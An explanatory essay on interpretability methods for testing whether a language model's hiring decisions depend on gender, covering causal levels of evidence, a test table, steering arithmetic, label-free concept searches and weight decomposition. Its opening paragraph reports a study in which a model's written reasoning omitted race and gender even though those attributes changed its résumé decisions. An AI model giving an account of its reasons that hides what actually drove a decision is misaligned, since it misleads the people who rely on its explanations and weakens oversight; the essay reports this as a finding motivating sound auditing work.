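To explain a decision by an attribute, researchers need evidence that the attribute contributed to that decision. Asking the model for its reasons isn't enough. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, yet the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

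- **Association:** gender is decodable from layer 20.
- **Intervention:** changing this direction changes the interview rate on these résumés.
- **Counterfactual:** this applicant would have got an interview if the model had represented her as a man.

Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. An accurate probe doesn't show that an edit would change anything, and an edit that changes the average interview rate doesn't explain an individual rejection. Evidence can also be incomplete within a level. If patching some attention heads changes the decision, a researcher has found one way to control it, but can't yet call it *the* mechanism because patching other heads might have the same effect.

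Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often wording goes beyond evidence. They found that 53.5% used stronger language than the method supported, or 47% if common phrases such as "the circuit" were interpreted charitably. Under their rules, saying that a model "uses" one thing to do another counts as a claim at the highest level. Language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately with one another. The study also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". It measures how a reader could interpret the claims, and doesn't show that half the findings are wrong.

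The sentence "this model used the applicant's gender" therefore needs several tests. Suppose the model has rejected Mary's application:

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Change names and pronouns across many résumés | Gender cues affect the decisions | They have no effect with this prompt, or effects in opposite directions cancel out |
| Probe for gender on new names and other cues | Gender is decodable | The model has no general gender signal there, or stores it in a form the probe can't read |
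| Move gender to the midpoint | The gap between women and men depends on this direction | Another route carries the effect, such as direct links from names |
| Write in the opposite gender | The decisions change as a gender variable predicts | The previous result came from damage, or the model doesn't read this value as gender |
| Check age, nationality and experience | The edit changes gender alone | One of the other attributes may explain the result |
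| Repeat with other cues, jobs and tasks | The model has a gender variable that it reuses | The variable is narrower, such as a type of first name |
| Repeat the edit on Mary's own résumé | This decision depended on the edited value | Gender affects decisions on average but didn't decide this one |

The first test may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the screening is fair. If the model treats Mary and John differently when everything else is the same, that is a problem whatever happens inside the model. But names also suggest age and class, so the test needs many pairs of names. It also needs realistic prompts, because the bias in hiring appeared only after the researchers added details about the company.

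Researchers shouldn't stop when a probe fails, because the later tests can still find a variable that the probe missed. However, a flexible method might also appear to find one that isn't there.

Setting the gender direction to the opposite gender can show how much of a name's effect on a decision passes through that direction. Suppose the model gives Mary's résumé a 55% chance of an interview and gives the same résumé 62% with John's name. If setting the direction to "male" raises Mary's chance to 60%, the direction accounts for 5 of the 7 percentage points. The other 2 may come from direct links between names and decisions, or from a part of the gender variable that the direction misses. Even if the edit closed the whole gap, that wouldn't prove that the direction is the model's gender variable, because such an edit may work through unintended pathways, as Barez and colleagues warn.

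Averages can also hide most of the effect. If changing the gender gets 8% of applicants an interview and makes another 5% lose theirs, the interview rate changes by only 3 points, although gender decided the outcome for 13% of applicants. The last test therefore uses Mary's own résumé.

Joshi and colleagues think researchers mostly can't establish claims about individual cases, because such claims require a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. This seems too pessimistic for language models. The same text gives the same activations (apart from small rounding differences), so a researcher can rerun Mary's résumé with one value changed and see what happens. It is still hard to show that the edit amounts to changing her gender. If the model also infers an age from "Mary", the researcher has to decide whether the male version of her should be the same age.

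### Assuming less

To fully reverse engineer a model, researchers have to find the variables it uses, so looking for each attribute on a chosen list isn't enough. They can still use what they know about a concept without labelling any examples.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hänni proposes searching for concepts by the relations they satisfy. The idea resembles a method that philosophers call Ramsification, which defines a theory's terms as whatever makes its statements most nearly true. For truth, the statements could be that a sentence and its negation have opposite values and that every sentence is clearly true or clearly false. If $t(x)$ is a candidate feature's value for the sentence $x$, between −1 and 1, a search could minimise

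$$\big(t(x) + t(\text{not } x)\big)^2 + \big(1 - |t(x)|\big)^2$$

The score is 0 if a sentence has the value 1 and its negation has the value −1. Nobody has to label which of the two is true. Earlier work used constraints like this and found a feature that correlated with the truth. Hänni suggests many more searches, such as looking in a model of a physical system for quantities that stay constant over time but differ between situations, as energy does. Nobody had run the new experiments when the post appeared.

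A search for gender could look for a feature whose value stays the same whenever a text mentions the same person and flips when a researcher reverses all the gendered words. This search needs no labels, such as a list of women's names. But a feature for "goes with *she*" would satisfy both rules, and so would one that marks only femaleness. Hänni acknowledges a similar problem with utilities, since the expected value of any quantity satisfies the same rules as a model's preferences. The method also depends on the researcher's assumptions, because the researcher still has to choose the concept and write the pairs of texts.

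Weight decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to trace the pathway from "princess" to "her", goes further by splitting the weights into simple parts before researchers assign concepts to them.

The advantage is clearest when attributes are correlated. Suppose the activations for the nurses and surgeons have one entry for gender and one for profession, and the next layer's weights on those entries are (0, 3). A gender probe would succeed on these activations, but the weights show that this layer uses only the profession entry.

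The split isn't always obvious. If a layer passes on both entries unchanged, two decompositions reproduce its weights exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A model's representation of gender and profession can be split into parts in two ways. The first split has one part for each attribute, and the second has one part for their sum and one for their difference. If women and nurses are coded as +1 and men and surgeons as −1, each person activates only one part of the second split. A method designed to find splits with few active parts would therefore tend to select the second, even if later layers use gender and profession separately. The weights of those later layers could show which split the model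 uses, so researchers have to decompose several layers together.

The original problem returns when researchers name the parts. Four-fifths of the nurses are women, so a researcher looking at the texts that most activate the profession part might call it "female". Testing that part on male nurses and female surgeons would expose the mistake, but the test requires labels for both gender and profession.
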